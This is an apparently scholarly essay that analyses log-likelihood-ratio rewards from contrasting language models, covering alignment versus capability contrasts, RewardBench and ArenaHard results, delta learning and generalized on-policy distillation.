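ArenaHard measures skill as well as preference, because the judge model often prefers an answer for being correct. A model could therefore raise its score by getting better at coding, without changing, for example, how it weighs caution against helpfulness. Xu and colleagues call the difference in scores an "alignment gap", but they could equally have called it a gap in general quality.

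Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct has the highest ArenaHard score in its family, 22.3, but Xu and colleagues report it as an exception to the trend that a wider score gap over the base model gives a better ratio. They suggest that its high score comes from more intensive SFT, not better alignment. They may well be right, but that means a wide gap in ArenaHard scores isn't enough. Someone choosing a pair would also need to know what produced the numerator model's score.

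The scores are also rather noisy for this purpose. Six of the eleven Mistral models score between 5.6 and 7.5. With 500 prompts, a win rate of about 7% has a standard error of about one point, so the order of these six is uncertain.

The Mistral SFT model has a larger discrepancy. It scores 1.3 in the table for the 221 pairs and 6.2 in another table, although both list the same checkpoint. The lower score is far below that of every preference-tuned Mistral model, but the higher one is above the 5.6 of the model tuned with KTO. The gap to the DPO model is 9.1 points using the lower score and 4.2 using the higher. Xu and colleagues do not explain the difference. The Llama SFT model also has two scores, but they are 3.1 and 3.3, so the choice between them matters little.

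Finally, all the models within a family are the same size. The experiment compares alignment contrasts with each other or with ratios between two tuned models. It includes no capability contrast between a large base model and a small one, so the correlation can't show whether a difference in size would produce the same signal.

### The iterated-DPO test

The hypothesis came from an experiment with models that had gone through several rounds of DPO. In iterated DPO, each round starts from the previous round's model and uses it as the reference. By the theory behind the implicit reward, the previous round's model should therefore be the denominator. Xu and colleagues compared it with earlier models from the same series, whose ArenaHard scores were as follows.

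| Model | Mistral-7B series | Llama-3-8B series |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 |
| SFT | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Initial DPO | 12.5 | 15.9 |
| One further round | 15.5 | 35.9 |
| Two further rounds | 16.7 | 41.2 |

RewardBench accuracy was significantly higher when the denominator was an earlier model (base or SFT) than when it was the true reference, and the base model was consistently the best choice. This fits the hypothesis, because the gap between the last two Mistral models is only 1.2 points, while the gap between the last model and the base model is 16.7.

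But the way rewards add up across training rounds can also explain the result. The last model's ratio to the SFT model is, up to scale, the sum of the implicit rewards from all three rounds, whereas its ratio to the true reference reflects only the last round. The last round alone is unlikely to be the best guide to human preference.

This is especially so because of how these models were trained. Xu and colleagues say that an external reward function labelled the new data in each round, but the checkpoints for the further rounds come from *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, which describes a method that needs no external reward function. The first further round used the ratio of the initial DPO model to the SFT model, with a length penalty, to pick the best and worst of several new answers. The next round used the ratio between the two most recent models for the same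 purpose. The training data also included some of the original UltraFeedback pairs, to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned from them.

The later rounds therefore taught each model to reproduce a reward that an earlier round had learned, and errors could accumulate. Using an earlier denominator recovers some of the original signal from UltraFeedback. This is consistent with the strict view that a round's ratio expresses the reward behind that round's labels, whether or not those labels are good.

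The initial DPO round is harder to explain under the strict view. Its labels came from UltraFeedback and its reference was the SFT model, but the base model still seems to have been the better denominator. Replacing the SFT model with the base model adds what the model learned from example answers to the ratio, but no further preference tuning, and that addition apparently helped here.

### Three pairings on RewardBench

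Xu and colleagues then looked more closely at three other Mistral-7B models: the DPO model Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO, the SFT model OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, and the base model Mistral-7B. The table gives accuracy in percent on each section of RewardBench.

| Ratio | Chat | ChatHard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO over SFT | 92.2 | 60.5 | 82.4 | 73.8 | 77.2 |
| DPO over base | 89.9 | 65.6 | 62.8 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
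| SFT over base | 79.6 | 65.6 | 52.8 | 70.0 | 67.0 |

The overall score is supposed to be the average of the four section scores. For DPO over base, that average is about 72.6, not the printed 71.9, but the error is too small to affect the ranking.

This ranking is the opposite of what one would expect from the iterated-DPO test. With the same numerator, the SFT denominator beat the base denominator by about five points. Xu and colleagues list no ArenaHard scores for the SFT and DPO models in this comparison, but the base model scores zero, the lowest possible score. The gap to the base model must therefore be at least as wide as the gap to the SFT model, yet the base denominator gave the worse reward.

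Almost all of the difference comes from the Safety section, where replacing the SFT model with the base model lowered accuracy by nearly 20 points. On the other three sections, DPO over SFT averages 75.5 and DPO over base averages 75.8. SFT over base is close to chance on Safety, so subtracting the base model adds a term with little information about which answer is safer.

Xu and colleagues do not discuss the conflict between the two experiments. Both used models built on Mistral-7B, so the same base model was the best denominator for one series of tuned models and a poor one for another. The width of the gap can't explain this difference, but the SFT data might, because the extra term depends on what the SFT model learned from its examples. Nobody seems to have tested this.

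### Adding instructions

The simple ratio of DPO to SFT scored 77.2%, below the 80.4% of an explicit reward model built on Mistral-7B. To improve the ratio, Xu and colleagues put instructions before the user's prompt when both models scored the answer. Under the safety instructions, for example, the assistant should decline harmful requests politely and recognise jokes. The added text also includes a sample question with a good answer, a bad answer and an explanation of the difference. Another model, Mixtral 8x7B, sorts each prompt by subject and selects the instructions, with none for ordinary chat prompts.

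This raised the overall score to 82.6%, above the explicit Mistral model but below ArmoRM's 90.4%. Most of the gain came from Reasoning, which rose to 88.0, and Safety, which rose to 91.0. ChatHard fell to 56.8, although it reached 69.7 when Xu and colleagues used the instructions for difficult chat questions on every prompt.

Contrasting two models seems to add something that instructions alone can't. When Xu and colleagues gave the DPO model the same instructions and asked it to judge the answers directly, it scored 50.0%, which is chance. They also contrasted a single model with itself, with and without the safety instructions. That ratio scored 82.3% on Safety but only 50% to 58% on the other sections.

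However, the ratio is very sensitive to wording. Adding the sentence "You are a helpful AI assistant" raised the overall score from 77.2% to 80.1% and the Reasoning score from 73.8% to 87.8%, though the sentence contains no information about mathematics or code. Because a generic prompt can change scores this much, it is harder to attribute differences of a few points to the gap between the models.

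Xu and colleagues may also have overfitted their safety instructions to RewardBench. They compared several versions on it and rejected a fifth guideline because it lowered the score. They acknowledge that differences between their sample questions could reflect noise or overfitting to a benchmark of only 2,850 examples. As a check, they had a model write safety instructions and used a different dataset to select among them. Combined with a sample question, the selected instructions scored 81.8% overall, compared with 82.5% for the hand-written version, so overfitting probably accounts for little of the gain.

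### Training on the labels

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the labels could improve another model. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, sampled answers to UltraFeedback prompts and tuned the model on pairs labelled by the ratio. For tuning they used SimPO, which relies on the average log-probability per token and has no reference model. The table gives the tuned model's win rates on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and on ArenaHard.

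| Source of labels | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.9 | 22.3 |
| SFT over base | 23.3 | 23.5 |
| SFT over base, with instructions | 27.5 | 30.4 |
| DPO over SFT | 39.9 | 34.6 |
| DPO over SFT, with instructions | 40.7 | 37.4 |
| ArmoRM | 55.2 | 30.6 |

Without instructions, labels from SFT over base raised the AlpacaEval score by only 0.4 points. Labels from DPO over SFT raised it by 17 points. The two ratios differed by only about ten points in accuracy on RewardBench, so accuracy well above chance does not guarantee useful training data.

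Xu and colleagues attribute the failure of SFT over base to a narrow gap in alignment, which makes the labels noisy. But the width of the gap is again not the only difference between the pairs, because only one has a preference-tuned numerator model. Xu and colleagues report no training run with labels from DPO over base, which would have helped to separate these explanations. That pair has the widest gap of the three, so under the hypothesis it should produce the best training data.

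The instructions made a larger difference to the weaker pair, raising its ArenaHard result from 23.5 to 30.4, about the same as with ArmoRM's labels. The gap alone doesn't account for this gain, because the instructions describe a good answer and the sample questions illustrate it. Together they supply some of the human preference that neither model had learned from comparisons.

Xu and colleagues also emphasise that their best labels beat ArmoRM's on ArenaHard, by 37.4 to 30.6, but ArmoRM's labels were ahead by 14.5 points on AlpacaEval. Length probably explains part of the disagreement, because ArmoRM's labels led to shorter answers than the ratio's labels did. When Xu and colleagues applied the safety instructions to every prompt, the tuned model's answers on AlpacaEval were 50% longer than the starting model's. Its ArenaHard score rose to 39.4, the highest of all, but its length-controlled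 AlpacaEval score was only 30.0. Every version scored between 8.0 and 8.3 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversations, so those scores are too close to show which labels were better.

### Later evidence

No independent group appears to have repeated the 221-pair experiment or varied the gap in a more controlled way. An undated blog post from Red Hat, where several of Xu and colleagues work, describes using the ratio to choose among several answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to each question about companies' financial filings. Accuracy rose from 65% to 78%. The post does not compare the ratio with other ways of choosing, such as taking the most common answer, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the ratio.

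*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* proposes a similar idea about training data, that a model can improve beyond the quality of the answers it learns from as long as one answer in each pair is better than the other. If so, this could help explain why labels from two modest Mistral models improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But the hypothesis is about the gap between two answers, not between the two models that score them, so it doesn't address which models to contrast.

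*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) questions whether a ratio is the right tool. It trains a weak model to label answers for a stronger one, and argues that DPO is needlessly complicated for this purpose, partly because its objective keeps the weak model close to a reference model when the task doesn't require it. Replacing the weak model's last layer with one that outputs a single score was more efficient and more effective. However, this approach needs labelled training data, which Xu and colleagues want to avoid.

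Changing the denominator may not fix the weaknesses of implicit rewards either. Xu and colleagues argue that a weak denominator makes the ratio more reliable across models. But Razin and colleagues trace the poor performance of implicit rewards on new answers to the use of token probabilities as a score, and a ratio with a weaker denominator still uses them.

The Tulu 3 implicit reward averaged 55.4% on *RMGAP*, which is also discouraging because this reward pairs a DPO model with that model's own SFT version, as Xu and colleagues advise. The benchmark is difficult, and even the best explicit reward model averaged only 70.0%. When picking the best of several answers, the Tulu 3 reward succeeded 31.1% of the time and the best explicit model 49.2%.

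## Whether a gap in capability alone can stand in for human preference

Xu and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether subtracting a small model's log-likelihoods from a large model's would label answers as people do. The argument that it wouldn't is that two base models of different sizes learned to predict the same text, and nothing in their training marked which answers people like. The main reply is that people often prefer the correct answer, and larger models are correct more often.

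### What the average ratio measures

Let P be the distribution of text on which developers trained both models. Training a base model raises the average log-probability that it gives to texts drawn from P. For any model, this average is

average over P of log model = −H(P) − KL(P, model)

H(P) is the entropy of P, which measures how unpredictable the text is even for a perfect predictor. Subtracting the amateur's average from the expert's removes the entropy:

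average over P of log(expert / amateur) = KL(P, amateur) − KL(P, expert)

The average capability contrast is therefore the amount by which the expert predicts the text better than the amateur does. Nothing in the formula depends on whether anyone approves of the text. For a single text, the same subtraction gives

log(expert / amateur) = log(P / amateur) − log(P / expert)

If the expert were a perfect predictor, the last term would be zero, and the score would be the amount by which the amateur underestimates how common the text is. An answer scores high when extra capacity helps predict it, for example because it contains a rare fact or stays consistent with something several paragraphs earlier. A stock phrase scores low because the amateur already predicts it well.

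Human preference affects the score only to the extent that it correlates with features to which the two models assign different probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of the replies on a forum are polite and 70% are rude. The amateur puts the polite share at 40% and the expert puts it at 32%. The log ratio of expert to amateur is then −0.22 for a polite reply and 0.13 for a rude one, so the contrast favours rudeness. If the amateur had put the polite share at 20% and the expert at 28%, the log ratio would be 0.34 for a polite reply and −0.11 for a rude one, and the contrast would favour politeness. The expert is more accurate in both cases, but which kind of reply the contrast favours depends on whether the amateur overestimates or underestimates the polite share.

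Giving both models the same preference tuning doesn't solve this problem, at least in theory. Suppose that each tuned model is the exact optimum for the same reward r and the same penalty β, starting from its own reference model. Then

log(large tuned / small tuned) = log(large reference / small reference) + r/β − r/β + a term that depends only on the prompt

The reward cancels, and the ratio ranks answers as it would have before preference tuning. In practice, a large model may learn the preferences better than a small one. The ratio would then contain some preference signal, but only the part the small model did not learn.

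### Derivations, refusals and misconceptions

A correct derivation is probably the best case for a capability contrast. Each step follows from earlier ones, so a model that can follow the argument predicts the next step better than one that can't. O'Brien and Lewis's gains on word problems fit this, but they depended on a weak amateur and a mild subtraction. *DoLa* (2023), which proposes contrasting a model's later layers with its earlier ones, also reports results for the ordinary size contrast with LLaMA-7B as the amateur. The subtraction lowered accuracy on the same word problems for all three larger LLaMA models, from 51.2% to 44.0% for the 65-billion-parameter model. *DoLa* suggests that this happened because LLaMA-7B could already reason to some extent.

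The same paper includes a test, FACTOR, in which the models only scored finished texts. Each question gives a long passage from a news or Wikipedia article and four continuations, one of them factually correct. Subtracting LLaMA-7B's scores raised accuracy in four of six comparisons and lowered it in two, and no change was larger than 1.8 points. The size contrast therefore did little to help distinguish correct continuations from incorrect ones.

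A gap in capability should be a poorer stand-in for human preference when people prefer a refusal. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to steal a neighbour's guitars. Many people would want the assistant to decline. But a refusal is short and formulaic, and a small base model can probably predict its wording nearly as well as a large one. A fluent plan for the theft contains details that a large model's extra knowledge helps it predict, and the plan is longer, so the differences add up over more tokens. A contrast between two base models should therefore favour the plan.

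A capability contrast can also favor declining to answer. In *DoLa*'s open-ended tests, the prompt mentioned "I have no comment" as a possible reply. Subtracting LLaMA-7B's log-likelihoods raised the share of such replies from 38.1% to 62.7% for the 33-billion-parameter model and from 19.1% to 44.6% for the 65-billion-parameter model. *DoLa* attributes this to the larger models' better instruction-following. Refusing shows skill when the prompt calls for it, but a request for help with theft usually contains no such instruction.

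Common misconceptions are a third case, and the evidence on them has changed over time. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite popular errors, such as the belief that people must wait 24 hours before reporting someone missing. Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced it in 2021 and found that larger base models were generally less truthful. This fits the argument above, because a popular error is common in the training text and a model predicts that text better once it has learned the error. If the large model has learned it and the small model hasn't, the capability contrast rewards the error.

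Later models did not follow this pattern. The table gives *DoLa*'s results for the LLaMA base models, in percent. The multiple-choice column gives the share of questions on which the model scored the best true answer higher than every false one.

| Model | Multiple choice | Truthful replies | "I have no comment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.6 | 30.4 | 2.9 |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 | 38.8 | 6.7 |
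| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 | 62.5 | 38.1 |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 | 50.2 | 19.1 |

The reply "I have no comment" counts as truthful, which inflates the 33-billion-parameter model's truthfulness score. Without those replies, the truthful share is about 28%, 34%, 39% and 38% from the smallest model to the largest, so truthfulness rose and then levelled off.

Truthfulness rises more clearly with size in instruction-tuned models. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports TruthfulQA scores of 45.4, 46.5 and 57.2 for instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. In *DeCoRe* (2024), the instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters was truthful on 65.5% of the questions it answered, and the one with 70 billion on 76.5%. However, each model declined roughly half the questions, and the two percentages are based on different sets of questions.

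One possible explanation is that even small models have now learned the popular errors, so larger models use their extra capacity to learn the rarer corrections. The capability contrast would then favour the truth. As with the polite and rude replies, its direction would depend on what the amateur had already learned.

The size contrast raised the share of LLaMA replies that were both truthful and informative from 32.4% to 44.4% for the 13-billion-parameter model, from 31.7% to 36.7% for the 33-billion model and from 34.8% to 43.4% for the 65-billion model. When the same contrasts ranked ready-made answers, the multiple-choice score rose only for the 33-billion model, by 1.3 points, and fell for the other two. A contrast that helps a model write truthful answers may therefore be a poor way to label them.

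### Scaling pre-training and tuning separately

Mitchell and colleagues tested what each kind of scale contributes by building two hybrids. In the notation of the grid, these are

up-scaled = small tuned + (large base − small base)

down-scaled = large tuned − (large base − small base)

The first hybrid is a small assistant with a capability contrast added, and the second is a large assistant with one removed. Comparing each hybrid with the assistant it started from shows how the capability contrast affects the answers.

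The experiment used three model families. The Llama 2 models had 7 and 70 billion parameters, and the Falcon models had 7 and 180 billion. The Llama 1 base models had 7 and 65 billion, but the largest available Vicuna model had only 33 billion, so capability and alignment are less cleanly separated in that family. Each system answered 256 prompts from Anthropic's collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and 256 questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The first set contains everyday requests, such as for film recommendations, and the second contains harder factual questions.

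GPT-4 judged factuality by counting the errors in each answer, and helpfulness by estimating the probability that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied. Mitchell and colleagues then rescaled the results so that the small tuned model scored 0 and the large tuned model scored 1.

Averaged over the three model families and both prompt sets, up-scaling produced nearly 70% of the factuality gain from using the large tuned model. Down-scaling tended to improve helpfulness more and factuality less. Up-scaling also consistently improved helpfulness somewhat, so helpfulness and factuality are not completely separate. This is unsurprising, since a critical user presumably also wants the facts to be right.

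In one published example, a user asked about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, and the small tuned model wrote a polite, well-organised reply. Adding the capability contrast greatly changed the probabilities at only two places, the calorie figure and one word in the caveat. The greeting, the structure and the closing offer of more help came almost entirely from the small tuned model.

The factuality scores are rather noisy. To check them, Mitchell and colleagues asked people whether each of 100 answers contained any factual error. People agreed with GPT-4 on only 61% of the answers, when guessing would have given about 50%. The researchers examined 30 of the disagreements themselves and judged GPT-4 right in 77%. This supports using GPT-4 instead of hurried annotators, but the check is small, and the researchers were judging an experiment they had designed.

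A further experiment is stronger evidence against the idea that capability can stand in for preference. Mitchell and colleagues used DPO to tune two copies of Llama 2 7B, one on judgements of helpfulness and the other on judgements of harmlessness. They then mixed the two implicit rewards, and changing the proportions moved the answers smoothly from more helpful to less harmful. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter base model with the 70-billion-parameter one, which adds a capability contrast, gave better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness.

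Two developers who disagree about how cautious an assistant should be would want different mixtures. But the capability contrast between the base models would be the same for both, because it doesn't depend on their preferences. The contrast can improve answers under either policy, but it can't be used to choose between them.

### Human readers against an automatic measure

In *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding For Open-ended Text Generation*, Su and Xu (2022) asked people to compare contrastive decoding with contrastive search, a method that uses only one model. Contrastive search considers the five or six most likely next tokens. It scores each one by its probability, minus a penalty if the model's internal representation of it closely resembles that of an earlier token. The penalty discourages repetition directly, without an amateur model.

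Both methods used GPT-2 XL to continue the news, Wikipedia and story openings from Li and colleagues' study, and contrastive decoding subtracted GPT-2 small's log-likelihoods. Four native speakers from an outside grading company compared continuations of 150 prompts and decided which text a human was more likely to have written. They considered coherence, fluency and whether the content was interesting. The table gives their choices and the MAUVE scores as percentages. MAUVE is the measure of resemblance to human text that Li and colleagues had used.

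| Domain | MAUVE, contrastive decoding | MAUVE, contrastive search | Readers chose contrastive decoding | Readers chose contrastive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 92.2 | 84.1 | 29.5 | 68.5 |
| Wikipedia | 91.5 | 78.0 | 33.0 | 65.0 |
| Stories | 93.2 | 84.7 | 32.0 | 67.0 |

Contrastive decoding had a higher MAUVE score than contrastive search in every domain, but readers chose contrastive search about twice as often. Su and Xu conclude that MAUVE does not accurately reflect human preferences. The two other automatic measures were consistent with the readers' choices. Contrastive search had higher diversity in all three domains and higher "coherence", the average log-probability per token that another language model, OPT-2.7B, gives to the continuation.

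This coherence measure is not a good substitute for readers' judgments either. Greedy decoding scores highest, with −0.47 on news against −1.39 for contrastive search, although the greedy text is almost entirely repetition. Su and Xu therefore recommend considering coherence and diversity together.

Part of the disagreement may come from the length of the texts. The continuations ran to 256 tokens, but the MAUVE calculation used only the first 128, so it would not reflect a decline in the second half. The published examples of contrastive decoding do get worse as they go on. One begins as military history and ends by repeating the words "company" and "platoon".

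Su helped invent contrastive search, so he was not a neutral judge of the two methods, although the outside graders reduce that concern. Both sets of texts came from decoding methods, so the study doesn't show how the ratio would rank finished texts. Still, text chosen for its high capability contrast can look human on an automatic measure and lose badly with readers. But readers in Li and colleagues' study preferred contrastive decoding to sampling, so the contrast captures part of what readers want.

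### Training on a larger model's answers

The best evidence that a capability gap alone can stand in for human preference comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. The researchers gave about 265,000 prompts to two instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and always marked the larger model's answer as better. They then used these pairs to tune the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tulu 3 with DPO, which raised the model's average on eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Tuning on the official Tulu 3 preference data, for which GPT-4o had scored answers from much larger models, raised it to 63.0.

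The researchers also had GPT-4o relabel the pairs, and its labels matched the size labels 80.5% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, so the disagreements made little difference overall. They did affect truthfulness, with TruthfulQA scores of 62.4 for GPT-4o's labels and 57.7 for the size labels, both well above the starting score of 46.8. Matching GPT-4o's labels is also not the same as matching people's. The paper cites an estimate that GPT-4's labels match those of human annotators only about 65% of the time.

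When the researchers read the pairs, they found some where only the larger model had solved a mathematics or coding problem. In others, the larger model gave more detail or showed its reasoning. Most people would count these as improvements, so preference and capability agree in such cases. Length doesn't seem to explain the result, because the larger model's answers were shorter on average. The small models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

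The paper also proves that this kind of training can work in logistic regression, a much simpler model. Here a model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on the angle between it and the correct direction. Training a student to prefer one teacher's labels to another's moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' directions. If the preferred teacher is closer to the correct direction, this difference points partly towards the correct direction, even when both teachers are worse than the student.

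The teachers' errors also affect the difference, and they are harmful when they align with the student's errors. This is unlikely if the errors are random and the space has many dimensions. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

But the proof assumes that the preferred teacher is better at the task, and a larger model may not be. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model refused unsafe requests somewhat more reliably than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, scoring 87.4 against 82.1. But it was much worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), scoring 57.6 against 71.1. After training on this pair's answers, Tulu's jailbreak resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7, while its refusal score hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the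 difference between the two Qwen models favored less safe behavior.

That explanation can't be complete, because the 3-billion-parameter Llama model resisted jailbreaks better than the 1-billion-parameter one, yet training on their answers lowered Tulu's score to 82.0. Training on the official preference data lowered it to 79.1. The researchers suspect that the prompts, which all three datasets shared, were partly responsible.

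A difference in size was not always enough to improve general performance either. The researchers tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o rate the answers on a five-point scale. The gains from training mostly grew with the gap in ratings, up to about 0.55 points, and then levelled off. But pairing the 72-billion model with the 32-billion or 14-billion one made Tulu worse than it was before training. DPO had lowered the probability of both answers in these pairs, which may be especially harmful when both are better than what the model being trained would write.

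### Who wrote an answer and what a ratio ranks first

In these experiments, the label depends only on which model wrote the answer, so it doesn't require computing a log-likelihood. The labels are useful if the larger model writes better answers on average. A log-likelihood ratio has to rank individual answers, regardless of which model wrote them, and it can rank a wrong answer first even when the larger model is right more often.

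Suppose that a question has three possible answers, with the invented probabilities below.

| Answer | Large model | Small model | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 40% | 0.41 |
| Wrong and simple | 30% | 58% | −0.66 |
| Wrong but elaborate | 10% | 2% | 1.61 |

If each model writes one answer, there is a 36% chance that only the large model is right and a 16% chance that only the small model is. When exactly one answer is correct, the size label is therefore right more than twice as often as it is wrong. But the log-likelihood ratio ranks the elaborate wrong answer first, because the small model almost never writes it.

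Sampling many answers from the large model and keeping the one with the highest ratio makes this worse. With 32 samples, this method would select the elaborate wrong answer about 97% of the time, which is the probability that that answer appears at least once.

The two methods are closer when each model has written one of the answers. The ratio's average is KL(expert, amateur) over the expert's own answers, which is never negative, and −KL(amateur, expert) over the amateur's, which is never positive. The ratio would therefore often be higher for the larger model's answer, in agreement with the size label. But when one model wrote both answers, as in Xu and colleagues' training data, there is no size label. Those answers are also much more similar in quality, and the success of delta learning is little evidence that the ratio can separate them.

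### The closest available test

Nobody appears to have published a test that scores human preference pairs by contrasting equally tuned models of different sizes. Xu and colleagues' SFT and base models are the same size, so that contrast doesn't qualify. *DHI* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It lists results for contrasts between Llama-2-chat models of different sizes on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, although its own method subtracts a model deliberately trained to get facts wrong.

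| Score used | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base alone | 28.7 | 43.3 | 20.8 |
| 7B chat alone | 37.6 | 54.6 | 28.1 |
| 70B chat alone | 37.7 | 59.0 | 29.8 |
| 13B chat minus 7B chat | 28.2 | 54.9 | 29.8 |
| 70B chat minus 7B chat | 33.7 | 60.0 | 33.0 |

MC1 is the multiple-choice measure from the LLaMA table above. MC2 is the share of total probability on true answers, and MC3 is the average share of a question's true answers that score higher than every false one. Subtracting the 7-billion-parameter model from the 70-billion one lowered MC1 by four points but raised MC3 by about three. MC2 rose by one point, which is hard to interpret because MC2 depends on the spread of the scores as well as their order. The average of the three measures stayed at 42.2.

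Tuning made a much larger difference than size here. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's MC1 score by almost nine points, while moving from the 7-billion to the 70-billion chat model raised it by 0.1. The questions have true and false answers, so a capability contrast should do better on them than on matters of taste or caution. Even so, Guo and colleagues' figures show no overall gain from the subtraction, at least for this older family of models.

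A direct test, which would take little compute, is to score the pairs in RewardBench with a large and a small model that have the same tuning, then repeat this with their base models. If the argument from prediction is right, the contrast between the large and small models should do best on Reasoning, where the preferred answer is usually the correct one, and worst on Safety. A high score on Chat would be much weaker evidence, because many of its pairs match a strong model's response against a weak model's.

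## Whether pairs that differ in both ways inherit both weaknesses

A mixed contrast, such as a large tuned model over a small base model, is the sum of an alignment contrast and a capability contrast. When it compares two answers, its margin is therefore also a sum:

mixed margin = alignment margin + capability margin

Each margin is the score of the answer people prefer minus the score of the other answer, so a positive margin means a correct ranking. The capability margin can make the alignment contrast's correct rankings wrong or its wrong rankings correct. Which happens more often depends on each margin's average size and how much it varies across answer pairs.

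### Adding the two margins

Suppose the alignment margin is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. It is positive for 84% of answer pairs, so the alignment contrast alone has a preference accuracy of 84%. Let the capability margin vary independently, with mean m and standard deviation 2. Variances of independent quantities add, so the mixed margin has mean 1 + m and standard deviation √(1 + 4), or about 2.24. The table gives the resulting accuracy for four values of m.

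| Mean capability margin (m) | Capability contrast alone | Mixed contrast |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 31% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 69% | 81% |
| 2 | 84% | 91% |

The top row might describe requests that people want an assistant to refuse, where a capability contrast probably favours the harmful answer. Adding that contrast to the alignment contrast reduces a good score to chance. The bottom row might describe mathematics, where the larger model is better at recognising the correct answer, and the mixture scores higher than either contrast alone.

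Adding the capability contrast can lower accuracy even when that contrast is better than chance on its own. When m is 1, it agrees with people on 69% of pairs, but adding it lowers accuracy from 84% to 81%, because it varies so much that it overturns more correct rankings than it fixes. Adding it stops lowering accuracy only when m reaches about 1.24, where the capability contrast alone would be 73% accurate.

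In this model, a mixed contrast is at least as accurate as the worse of its two parts if at least one part does no worse than chance. It inherits both weaknesses in full only where both parts do worse than chance. For example, if both are 40% accurate and vary equally, the mixture is 36% accurate.

The standard deviations are invented, but there is some reason to expect the capability margin to vary more than the alignment margin. Preference tuning penalises distance from the reference model, whereas no similar penalty keeps a small model close to a large one.

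The assumption that the margins are independent is harder to defend. Both ratios are sums over tokens, so both can rise with an answer's length, and their errors would then tend to coincide. Accuracy in the third row falls from 81% to 78% if the correlation between the margins is 0.5, and rises to 88% if it is −0.5.

### The Mistral scores

The three Mistral-7B pairings that Xu and colleagues tested on RewardBench show the same kind of addition with real models. Keeping the DPO model in the numerator and replacing the SFT model with the base model in the denominator adds the term log(SFT / base) to the log ratio.

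All three models have the same size and pre-training, so the added term reflects what a model learned from example answers, not a difference in size. The comparison can show the effect of adding a second term to a preference signal, but not the effect of a capability contrast.

The normal model fits the scores fairly well. On Safety, SFT over base was only 52.8% accurate, and replacing SFT with base as the reference for DPO lowered accuracy from 82.4% to 62.8%. The model reproduces this drop if the margin of SFT over base varies about 3.4 times as much as the margin of DPO over SFT. With the same ratio, it predicts that DPO over base will be 88% accurate on Chat, 68% on ChatHard and 75% on Reasoning. The actual figures were 89.9%, 65.6% and 71.9%.

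This rough calculation uses one fitted number and doesn't establish that the margins are normal or independent. But it suggests that the added term did so much harm on Safety because it varied enough to outweigh the more accurate term.

Berdoz and colleagues' test with smaller Llama models in the denominator changed size and tuning together. Research on distillation separates the two differences better.

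### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to behave like another, the teacher, which is often larger. In on-policy distillation the student writes its own answer to a prompt, and the teacher then computes the probability that it would have given to each token. The reward for a token is

log teacher(token) − log student(token)

Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive reward and lowers the probability of the others. "On-policy" means the student learns from text it generated itself, mistakes included, instead of from the teacher's answers. The method gives feedback at every token, while reinforcement learning on problems with a right answer usually gives one reward at the end.

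The average of this reward over the student's own text is −KL(student, teacher). It reaches its maximum of zero when the two models are identical, so plain on-policy distillation trains the student to imitate the teacher, and the ratio only measures how far the student still is from the teacher.

### A reference model and a scaling factor

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, bring a third model into this objective by adding and subtracting its log-probability:

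average of log(teacher / student) = average of log(teacher / reference) − KL(student, reference)

The right-hand side has the same form as the objective in preference tuning, with β equal to 1 and log(teacher / reference) as the reward. The reference cancels, so it can be any model at all. Yang and colleagues then multiply the reward by a scaling factor λ and call the result generalized on-policy distillation, or G-OPD:

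maximise: λ × average of log(teacher / reference) − KL(student, reference)

The factor λ is simply 1/β. For whole answers, and up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the best student satisfies

log student = log teacher + (λ − 1) × log(teacher / reference)

At λ = 1, G-OPD is plain distillation. When λ is between 0 and 1, the student ends up between the reference and the teacher, and when λ is above 1, it moves past the teacher, away from the reference. The formula is O'Brien and Lewis's decoding score with λ − 1 in place of β, so G-OPD trains a single model to reproduce approximately what contrastive decoding computes from two models each time it generates text.

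Yang and colleagues began with models of equal size. The student was the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in its non-thinking mode, which answers without first writing out a long chain of reasoning. The teachers were copies of the student trained further by reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. The reference was the student's starting model. Since the teachers started from the same model, the log-likelihood-ratio reward was a pure alignment contrast, although the tuning taught correctness rather than human preference.

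With λ at 1.25, the student averaged 48.0% on four sets of competition mathematics problems, compared with 46.5% for plain distillation and 46.0% for the teacher. On three coding tests, the student averaged 62.1%, plain distillation 60.8% and the teacher 61.2%. With a teacher that had received more reinforcement learning, the gain in mathematics over plain distillation was smaller (52.2% against 51.7%).

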